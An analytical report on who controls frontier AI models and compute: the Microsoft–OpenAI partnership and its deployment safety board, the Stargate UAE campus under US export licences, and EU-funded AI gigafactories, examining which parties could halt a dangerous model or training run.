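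Most of this probably ended in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reports that it has. The share is 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire relays a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion in total. But the April announcement does not mention research methods, the compute thresholds or the guardrails for later models. If the October rule on research survives, a panel could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods before 2030.

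An AGI declaration was never a good way to deal with a dangerous model. The experts could act only after OpenAI made one, and they would have judged how capable the system was. The companies had another body to decide whether a model was safe to release.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. OpenAI (2023) reported that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. The board had no authority over training.

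Microsoft described the procedure in its submission to the UK government that year. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. Staff then prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The documents included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft reviewed the model separately once it had built it into a product.

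Formally, each company had a say in the other's releases, but OpenAI's account does not name the board's members or explain how many each company appointed and what happened when they disagreed. Each company could block the other if they had equal votes and approval needed a majority, but OpenAI could only advise if Microsoft had the casting vote.

The board's first major case was GPT-4, which Microsoft appears to have released in India without waiting for approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing there in 2022. He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users and did nothing to stop a wider release. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

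Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later evidence supports its main point. A New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that the Indian release used a version of GPT-4 that the board had not yet evaluated. The court dismissed Musk's claims, which concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit.

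Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she was worried about the precedent and said OpenAI needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". OpenAI's 2023 account mentioned "valuable lessons" from the board's review of GPT-4 but left out India.

The board had the authority to approve a release but apparently no practical way to prevent one, because Microsoft had the model, the servers and the search engine. OpenAI could have addressed this by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys until the board approved, using confidential computing to provide them only to an approved program. Microsoft could still have complained about a delay, but it could not have run the model until OpenAI provided the keys.

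It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The companies' main partnership announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not mention it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, who accept or reject them under the oversight of a committee of OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a separate internal process for testing and sign-off. The joint board may still meet, but it has more probably lapsed or lost its power to approve releases.

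### If Microsoft thought a model was unsafe

Microsoft's simplest option would be to keep the model out of its own products. Its framework commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. But the framework focuses on Microsoft's most advanced models and other companies' models that Microsoft retrains heavily. An OpenAI model offered unchanged might instead fall under Microsoft's broader rules for AI products, which also require testing.

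Until April 2026, Microsoft could have restricted a model's release much more by refusing to host it. Azure was the only cloud through which outside software companies could get ordinary direct access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would have had nowhere else to offer a model that Microsoft rejected. Now it can go to Amazon or another host. If the revenue share still covers sales through other clouds, as the February statement said it did, Microsoft would collect its percentage even on a model it had judged too dangerous to sell.

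Microsoft might argue that OpenAI's promise to ship products on Azure first lets Microsoft delay a release. The promise applies "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so it would not cover a model that Microsoft could host but had refused for safety reasons. However, the phrase seems to be about technical features, and a court would probably hesitate to read it as giving Microsoft a safety veto.

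Withholding capacity has also become a weaker threat. When Microsoft was the exclusive supplier, it could have halted OpenAI's growth by declining to provide new machines. The right of first refusal removed that power, because OpenAI could go to another supplier if Microsoft declined. Cutting off existing machines would still hurt OpenAI, especially during a training run at an Azure site. Microsoft's standard terms allow limited suspensions, but Microsoft has not said in its announcements whether the same terms apply to OpenAI.

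A shutdown would also be expensive for Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. A shutdown would put that income at risk and probably reduce the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. Microsoft has also been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025, so OpenAI could accuse it of using safety to hold back a competitor.

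Microsoft's shares give it less control than their value suggests. Nadella testified that he had no advance warning when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, according to Courthouse News. In the days that followed, Altman and others asked for his opinion on possible directors, and he objected to two because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors. Another candidate, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. He testified that the board could have ignored him. The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders listened to their main supplier, but not that Microsoft used its influence for safety.

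If Microsoft had evidence that a model was dangerous, it could take that evidence to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it can request that OpenAI delay a release until certain safeguards are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so. Going to the committee would be a better way to stop a release than switching off servers, because a delay by OpenAI would apply on every cloud.

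### If Microsoft released a model against OpenAI's advice

OpenAI has few ways to stop Microsoft from using a model once OpenAI has handed it over. In 2023, OpenAI told the UK government that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with no outside company except Microsoft. The October 2025 terms confirmed that Microsoft's rights cover weights and the code for running and retraining models. If Microsoft runs a copy on its own servers, OpenAI cannot cut off access by blocking an account, as it could with an ordinary customer.

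The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raises the possibility that, if OpenAI must share its models, Microsoft could decide whether an unsafe one reaches the public, however careful OpenAI is. But the post also notes that Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot with a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI had trained to behave better, which suggests that Microsoft did not receive every new version immediately.

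Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 despite OpenAI's warnings about the risks of releasing it early, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a report by The Wall Street Journal. The chatbot then gave users inaccurate and biased answers.

OpenAI could sue if Microsoft broke a term of the licence, and the "appropriate safety guardrails" term would help if it is still in force and a court could tell what it requires. OpenAI could delay giving Microsoft its next model, though that might itself breach the licence. It could make the dispute public, which would embarrass both companies. Its strongest threat used to be the AGI clause, which let its board declare AGI without anyone else's agreement and shut Microsoft out of later models. OpenAI gave up that power in the same negotiations that freed it to use other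 hosts.

OpenAI can now threaten to move new work to Amazon, Oracle or CoreWeave if Microsoft ignores its warnings, although it still has to honour its Azure commitments. That threat might make Microsoft more careful about the next release, but it would not remove a model that Microsoft's customers were already using. To do that, OpenAI would need a clause requiring Microsoft to suspend a model at OpenAI's request while an independent expert reviewed the danger. The companies have not mentioned such a clause in their announcements.

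## Stargate UAE and the Gulf data centres under US export licences

Microsoft and OpenAI are both American, so the US government can give lawful orders to either of them. It has less control over Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans to run its models. The company building it is G42, an Emirati AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. The campus depends on American chips, so the US government influences it mainly through export licences, which are permissions to ship controlled goods abroad.

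### Who does what in Abu Dhabi

The partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 as a 1-gigawatt cluster within a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* reports that G42 builds the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

| Layer | Company |
|---|---|
| Buildings | Khazna Data Centers, part of G42 |
| Chips | Probably G42, possibly with Oracle; NVIDIA supplies them |
| Network equipment and security | Cisco |
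| Running the machines | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Main workload | OpenAI |

SoftBank is a "strategic partner" with no stated role. Khazna's staff will probably handle building access, power and cooling, as SB Energy's will in Ohio, though the partners have not said so explicitly.

Funding flows in both directions between the UAE and the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States, but doesn't break down who pays for the cluster. G42 presumably bears much of the cost. Its investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the American firms Microsoft and Silver Lake. OpenAI may soon rely more on money from the region, because funds there were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across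 energy, government, investment*.

Sources disagree about who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)", but adds that reported export agreements would let "G42 and/or Oracle" buy 100,000 chips a year. The first approvals, in October 2025, reportedly went only to American companies such as Oracle, which would suggest that Oracle owns some of the chips. G42 received its own approval a month later, for up to 35,000 chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough to fill about 100 megawatts of capacity, which is half of the first phase. Oracle may own the rest, or G42 may have bought more since July 2026, when it stopped needing a licence. Ownership matters because the US government can give orders directly to Oracle but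 has to bargain with G42.

In December 2026 Khazna said it had finished the first two buildings, which can supply 200 megawatts of computing. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, the testing before normal use. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

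Epoch AI estimated that the two buildings would be running by 1 December, which now looks slightly early. It estimates that they will hold the equivalent of 253,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and that the full gigawatt will be ready around January 2028, with the equivalent of about 2 million. Its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so the 2028 date depends on assumptions about how fast Khazna can build eight more halls.

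### How a licence binds a foreign owner

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the export of advanced chips. It cannot regulate a data centre in Abu Dhabi directly, so it relies on the owner's need for chips.

1. US rules follow the chip. They cover its export, its re-export to a third country and its transfer within the UAE, so an Emirati owner may need permission even to pass a chip to the company next door.
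2. The seller applies for a licence and names the buyer and the users. BIS can refuse, limit the number of chips, or attach conditions. It can specify which customers may use the chips, who may enter the building or log in from abroad, how the owner must guard the site, and what it must report.
3. The owner accepts the conditions because it has no other lawful way to get the chips.
4. Officials check the owner's reports and may ask to inspect. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities.
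5. If the owner breaks a condition, BIS can refuse the next shipment.

The last step is a strong threat while most of the campus is still empty. G42's first approval covered 35,000 chips, and the partnership between the two countries allows up to 500,000 a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The threat weakens as the halls fill but never quite disappears, because chips age and the owner will want newer ones.

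Refusing a shipment does not affect the chips already installed in a data centre. BIS could punish an owner for running a forbidden training job by refusing its next order, but the job would probably have finished by the time that order was due.

### Conditions that nobody has published

Stargate UAE launched in May 2025, before the US and UAE governments had settled the terms. The Commerce Department had just rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era set of limits on chip exports, but older rules still required its approval for every sale to the UAE. In June, G42 had a site and well-known partners but no agreement on who could own the chips or what security they needed, and it was still negotiating in October.

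In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* cleared G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. Most of what outsiders know about security at G42's data centres comes from G42 or from press reports.

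| Subject | Published by the US government | Reported, or described by G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | No details | G42 screens them |
| Access | No details | G42 employs no Chinese nationals at the sites; licences limited remote use from China |
| Physical security | Required, without details | G42 keeps the computing equipment separate from cameras and cooling systems |
| Reporting | Required, without details; BIS monitors compliance | G42 records activity inside its data centres in real time |

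G42's entries in the table come mostly from Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), published while G42 was still seeking the November approval. G42 also said that it watches for changes in a customer's computing that might mean the customer is building a model large enough to threaten national security. This is close to the monitoring that Heim and colleagues wanted from hosts. But the customer at Stargate UAE is OpenAI, which is already expected to do large training runs.

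In February 2026 G42 also offered to let the US government monitor the use of its clusters. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. He said the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that could show US officials whether anyone was using its clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

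Official statements about this monitoring are more cautious than TNW, which treats it as something G42 was already building. G42 announced only an "intent to develop" the system. In April, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared picture. Helberg also limited the promise to clusters "used and owned by G42", which may exclude Stargate UAE because OpenAI will use it.

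### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured trading partners. Some press reports took this to mean that anyone in the country could now buy advanced chips without a licence, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects. The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement and exempts a list of approved recipients:

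- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. US controls on particular dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone.

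Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is fair as a description of the number of chips, but its broader claim about "state-backed Emirati companies" is too strong, because the rule excludes state-owned companies that BIS has not approved by name. G42's and Core42's approval also expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again.

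The more serious criticism is that the rule doesn't replace the old licence conditions with public standards for guarding a data centre or reporting an incident. G42 no longer needs a licence, so the US government can't use one to impose new duties on it. Just Security argues that the limits on remote access from China also lapsed. G42 may well have kept all its security measures, but the US government has lost one way to require them.

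Washington may recover some of that influence through ownership. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

Humain still needs licences, so the US government has more direct control over its future purchases. The company hopes to buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips and to develop data centres with xAI, including a 500-megawatt site, according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. Its first approval covers about 6 per cent of those chips. Humain could therefore lose access to most of the chips it wants if it breaks the conditions, unless BIS first gives Saudi Arabia the same exemption.

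### The promises G42 made to Microsoft

Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. American intelligence agencies had raised concerns about G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the Gulf chip deals, the Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment.

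Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, according to Microsoft, which says they developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It is binding and covers security, trade law, business integrity and responsible AI development. TNW adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The text is not public, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could suspend G42's service after a bad audit or had to report its findings to the US government.

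Under the Stargate export licence terms, the government sets the conditions and can withhold chips. Under the assurance agreement, Microsoft checks its own business partner, G42, and would lose money if it exposed a scandal there because it owns shares in the company. However, the agreement covers how G42 uses AI as well as where the chips go. It also does not depend on an export licence, so the July rule should not have ended Microsoft's rights.

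OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE does not mention an agreement of this kind. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, so they will see more of its daily running than an auditor would. But seeing a problem in Khazna's part of the building is of limited use without a contractual right to have it fixed.

### How much foreign computing do American companies run?

The US government can also act through the operator. Under international law, a state may regulate its own companies even when they act abroad (the nationality principle). The country where a data centre stands also has a claim to jurisdiction (the territorial principle). The US government can therefore give orders to OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE, and the UAE government can give orders to everyone on the site.

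In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this legal hold extends. They used an AI search tool to look for data centre projects in 193 countries and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. For each project, they recorded the operator, defined as a company that ran the facility or provided its cloud service.

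American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share was 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, accounting for 5 per cent of the value. This is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its data centres.

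These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which held 36 per cent of the value. Leaving those projects out raises the American share of the value to 75 per cent, but that is probably too high, since a well-known American cloud company is easier to identify than a local firm. They also used investment as a proxy for computing power. Their data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and most of the other very large projects existed, so the results don't describe the market of 2026.

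The study's definition of an operator also combines jobs that different companies can do. Under this definition, Stargate UAE would count as American-operated because Oracle and OpenAI run the machines, although an Emirati company built the data halls and probably controls physical access to them.

The US government has leverage over an American operator abroad because the operator has staff, money and other data centres in the United States. An American court can fine Oracle whatever happens in Abu Dhabi. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires American technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. But that law concerns data, so officials would need some other legal power to halt a training run.

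Richardson and colleagues point out that a government can claim jurisdiction without having control. Oracle cannot carry out an order if somebody has locked its engineers out, and UAE law might forbid its local staff to obey. Oracle's being an American company also doesn't give Washington any authority over Khazna's guards.

### If Washington orders a stop and Abu Dhabi objects

Suppose US officials lawfully order OpenAI and Oracle to shut down a model in Abu Dhabi because criminals are using it to attack power grids. If the companies have kept remote control of the machines, they can shut it down within minutes, even while Khazna keeps supplying electricity.

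Abu Dhabi would have good reason to object to a broad shutdown. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, so a shutdown might interrupt public services for people who had done nothing wrong. The government could order local employees to keep the system running, or threaten OpenAI's and Oracle's other business in the country. The companies would probably still obey Washington, because most of their assets are in the United States, but they would have a strong incentive to delay and negotiate.

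An order to stop one model would be easier to defend than an order to stop the cluster. The US and UAE governments could agree in advance on who may give such an order and how the UAE could challenge it afterwards.

US officials would find it harder to enforce an order to stop on a cluster that G42 both owned and ran. No American operator could carry out the order, so they would have to ask G42 to stop and threaten to withhold future chips if it refused.

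### If Abu Dhabi seizes the site

A government that used soldiers to seize the campus would gain its buildings, power supply and chips. It might also gain OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had encrypted the weights and kept the keys out of the soldiers' reach.

The chips would still work. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would take about six days to pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old US executive order. The UAE would also need people who could train a frontier model, and Just Security doubts that G42 has enough. Running an open model would be much easier.

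A seizure by the UAE government might not break the chip rule, because UAE government agencies may receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule's text therefore appears to allow a transfer from G42 or Oracle to a ministry. BIS could respond by changing the rule, cutting off further shipments and pressing the American suppliers to stop their support. The UAE would also risk its investments in the United States and the two countries' military alliance.

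All this makes a seizure unlikely. A more plausible danger is pressure on the operators during a crisis, such as a demand that Oracle prioritise government work or let security officials into the data halls. An American company with a large business in the Gulf might find it easier to comply than to ask its embassy for help.

### If missiles hit the campus

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, and that Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

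The campus depends on the UAE's armed forces and allies for protection against missiles, which an export licence cannot provide. In a missile attack, Khazna's staff would have to decide within minutes whether to evacuate. OpenAI could move users' requests elsewhere more easily than a training run.

A damaged building is also harder to secure. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews may need to enter halls where locks and cameras no longer work, and disks holding model weights could go missing. OpenAI should be able to revoke the encryption keys from outside the country as soon as an attack begins. It could also keep its most dangerous models off the site and use Abu Dhabi for models whose theft would do less harm.

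To strengthen the campus's defences, UAE officials may spread its later phases across the country, put some facilities underground and place the most sensitive ones inside mountains, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42 says work is going as planned. Spreading out the halls would limit the damage from any one strike but give the operators more sites to guard. Underground halls would be harder for outsiders to monitor, since groups such as Epoch AI rely on satellite images.

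### Trade the chips or withhold them?

Supporters of the exports see the UAE as a proven partner. BIS bases its July decision on the country's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argues that the decision will strengthen AI security. Microsoft and NVIDIA opposed the stricter Biden-era rules partly because they thought allies who were refused chips would turn to China. A campus full of Chinese chips would not be subject to US licence conditions or have an American operator.

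Critics think the United States gave up its influence for too little. Just Security finds that the UAE made no new security commitments in return for the July rule, and warns that China may reach American chips through Gulf data centres. Democrats in Congress share the worry about diversion. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* also describes how Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump returned to office. Helberg has denied that the investment bought access to chips, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. The allegation still matters for enforcement, because G42 has less reason to fear a refusal if it believes the White House would overrule BIS.

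G42's record gives the critics' case some support. It removed Huawei's equipment when it wanted Microsoft's investment, and offered to let Washington monitor its clusters when it wanted more chips. But the same record supports selling chips in stages, since a flat refusal would have won neither concession. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives BIS another chance to bargain. BIS could ask for incident reports and a tested way to stop a single model, as well as protection against diversion to China.

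Selling G42 to American investors would strengthen the US government's legal control, which is also the aim of US limits on foreign ownership of nuclear reactors. But the guards and technicians in Abu Dhabi would still be subject to Emirati law.

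## Europe's jointly owned public supercomputers and AI gigafactories

European governments jointly buy and own AI computers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body whose members include the EU, more than thirty countries and several industry associations. The US government, by contrast, owns no part of the Abu Dhabi campus, so it has to work through chip exports and American companies.

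EuroHPC JU's supercomputers mostly serve science, but they also train AI models. It is now choosing companies to build "AI gigafactories", sites large enough for frontier training. It will buy computing time there, but the companies will own the sites.

### Who owns JUPITER

Under its 2021 founding regulation, EuroHPC JU owns its most powerful supercomputers, and a national computing centre houses and runs each one through a hosting agreement. This makes EuroHPC JU a non-operating owner, like Blackstone in its data centre venture with Digital Realty.

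The largest machine is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. The EU provided half of its €500 million budget, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided a quarter each. JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), so it can supply roughly 210 million chip-hours a year. Computing time is divided in proportion to funding, so EuroHPC JU can offer half of those hours, about 105 million, to users across Europe, and Germany allocates the other half.

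This formula determines whose applicants can use the machine, but not who has the authority to stop them. If a project using Germany's share of the computing time alarmed EuroHPC JU, the JU could invoke its rights as owner, but Jülich's staff would have to end the job.

Smaller machines also have separate owners and hosts. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026) describes a new AI supercomputer that EuroHPC JU will own and that a technology park in Sofia will house.

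### Getting time on a machine

Researchers from universities, public bodies and companies may apply for the EU's share of computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* limits eligibility to applicants in EU countries and in countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, says in its guide *EuroHPC Projects* that the time is for research and development only and that host centres may impose their own restrictions.

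For regular allocations, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the applications by scientific and technical excellence and recommends which to approve. The host then sets up the accounts. At Vega, a supercomputer in Slovenia, successful applicants send the support team a data protection form and a login key, according to IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*. Because the host creates the logins, it can also disable them, so it can suspend a user fastest. EuroHPC JU could presumably demand a suspension under its hosting agreement, but the host would have to carry it out.

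The application process gives EuroHPC JU information that commercial hosts lack. EuroHPC JU has templates for a project plan, a progress report and a final report, so its reviewers should know what a training run is for. But the reviewers rank projects by excellence, and a plan to train a model that designs viruses could be excellent science. They already read the plans, so assessing dangerous capabilities too would take little extra work.

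Paying customers may get less scrutiny. In 2021, the EuroHPC JU planned to sell up to 20 per cent of its computing resources for commercial use without peer review, though only for civilian purposes.

The civilian limit seems to be loosening. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) opens the supercomputers to public and private users without mentioning such a limit, and adds "security-use needs" to the purposes that EuroHPC JU's technology should serve. Datsikas (2025) had already listed defence among the sectors for EuroHPC JU's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for AI companies. A strict civilian limit would keep armies off the supercomputers but do little to stop a university or start-up from developing a dangerous model.

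### Seven sites and €1 billion

The same regulation, in force since January 2026, is the legal basis for the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU opened the bidding on 30 July and hopes to support up to seven sites.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU funding per site | €100 million | €200 million |
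| Possible EU funding per site from the next budget | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. JUPITER would need four months to reach it, with nobody else using the machine. But the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should hold about two and a half times the minimum computing capacity of a finished large gigafactory.

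The EU has committed €1 billion, and the participating countries must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027. Companies must provide most of the money, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

EuroHPC JU has not announced any winners. It originally wanted every bid by 12 November, but later moved both deadlines and gave the medium sites until February so that governments could complete their budgets. In July it expected to choose the winners in early 2027, with sites opening within 18 months, but the medium sites may now take longer. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are one group of bidders (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

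### Buying time instead of a share

The regulation offered two ways to support a gigafactory. The EU could pay for up to 17 per cent of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or it could promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. The winning consortium of companies pays to build the site, and public payments begin only when the site is ready for use.

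The public will probably get less computing by buying time than by owning a share, because the price of time also has to cover buildings, electricity and staff. Suppose a site's equipment costs €1.2 billion and the consortium would charge €2 billion for all the computing it can provide over five years. With its €200 million, the EU could own about 17 per cent of the equipment and receive the same share of the time, or it could buy only 10 per cent of the time.

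A large site's firm public funding, including the countries' minimum contribution, is €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about that much every day. Public buyers could threaten to withhold payment if a site broke its contract, but a consortium with bigger customers might not be very worried.

The public buyers get some priority. If they need to train a very large model, the consortium must try to give them a single block of chips. But the tender's governance rules don't give them a right to have someone else's training run stopped.

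### Foreign companies, foreign customers and American chips

The tender accepts companies from any OECD country, so American companies may join a consortium. They may not lead one, because the lead company (the coordinator) must be under EU control. The test for control covers vetoes, board seats, and commercial and financial ties as well as majority ownership.

The ownership rules for the host are weaker. The host must be established in an EU country, and its own staff or the coordinator's must do the critical technical work inside the EU. The tender forbids subcontracting core operations to companies established outside the EU, but it does not expressly require EU ownership of the host. On paper, the European subsidiary of an American cloud company might qualify, but it would have trouble meeting the requirement to protect the site from foreign law, because US courts can order its parent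 company to hand over data.

The security rules are more detailed than anything the partners in Stargate UAE have published. Operational data and activity logs must stay in the EU. Bidders must explain how they will protect the buildings, encrypt data, manage the keys and recover from a disaster. Sites that handle sensitive work must also follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The staffing rules call for professional qualifications but don't mention background checks.

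A large customer, such as a global cloud company, that rents part of a gigafactory may run that part itself, and its services are exempt from the rules on European control and data location. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that bidders may want such customers because European demand may not fill the sites at first, and that the companies with enough demand probably include the ones Europe hopes to depend on less.

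The exception does not cover user screening, so the consortium must screen everyone who uses the site, including the cloud company's own customers. This closes a gap in ordinary hosting contracts, where a host may never learn who its customer's customers are. But it may be hard in practice. If the cloud company runs its own software, the consortium will depend on it for customers' names and for a way to stop a single job. Without that help, the consortium might have to cut off the whole rented section.

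The chips will remain American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The US government could therefore restrict future shipments, as it can for the Gulf. Bidders must plan for export controls and for a European-controlled software system within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

### What governments must approve

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that help fund it. The consortium needs its approval before it

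- gives access to users from outside the EU who might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security
- makes major changes to the site's ownership, control or finances, or moves critical assets out of the EU
- significantly changes the site's strategic purpose

Governments can refuse a change of owner at a gigafactory even though they own none of the machines, which is an unusual power for a customer.

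EuroHPC JU's voting rules favour the main funders. Its Governing Board needs at least 75 per cent of all votes to decide matters concerning each governance body. The EU has half the votes, and the participating countries divide the other half in proportion to what they have committed to that site. If one country contributes €120 million and another €80 million, they have 30 and 20 per cent of the votes. The EU and the larger contributor can pass a decision with 80 per cent, but the EU and the smaller one have only 70 per cent. The EU and the larger contributor can therefore each block a decision.

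Vetoes can prevent a hasty sale, but they would work poorly in an emergency, when somebody has to act within minutes and absent members' votes still count towards the total. The regulation also preserves the consortium's "management and operational autonomy", so the consortium would normally decide whether to shut down a job.

### Dangerous models

Public funding has produced written rules that private ventures either lack or keep secret. The EU attached conditions to its gigafactory funding and had to publish them so that companies could bid. They cover who may lead a gigafactory, where its data must stay and which changes need government approval. By contrast, the published version of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI omits the security standards. Joint ownership doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the gigafactory rules are detailed even though the EU will own no share of the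 sites.

Most of the conditions concern foreign influence, eligibility and the fair use of public money. Suppose a French start-up trains a model at a gigafactory and finds that the model could help someone make a deadly virus. The start-up is European, its data stays in the EU and nobody is selling the site, so nothing would require the governance body's approval. If the start-up were Chinese, the governments might have to approve its access before training began.

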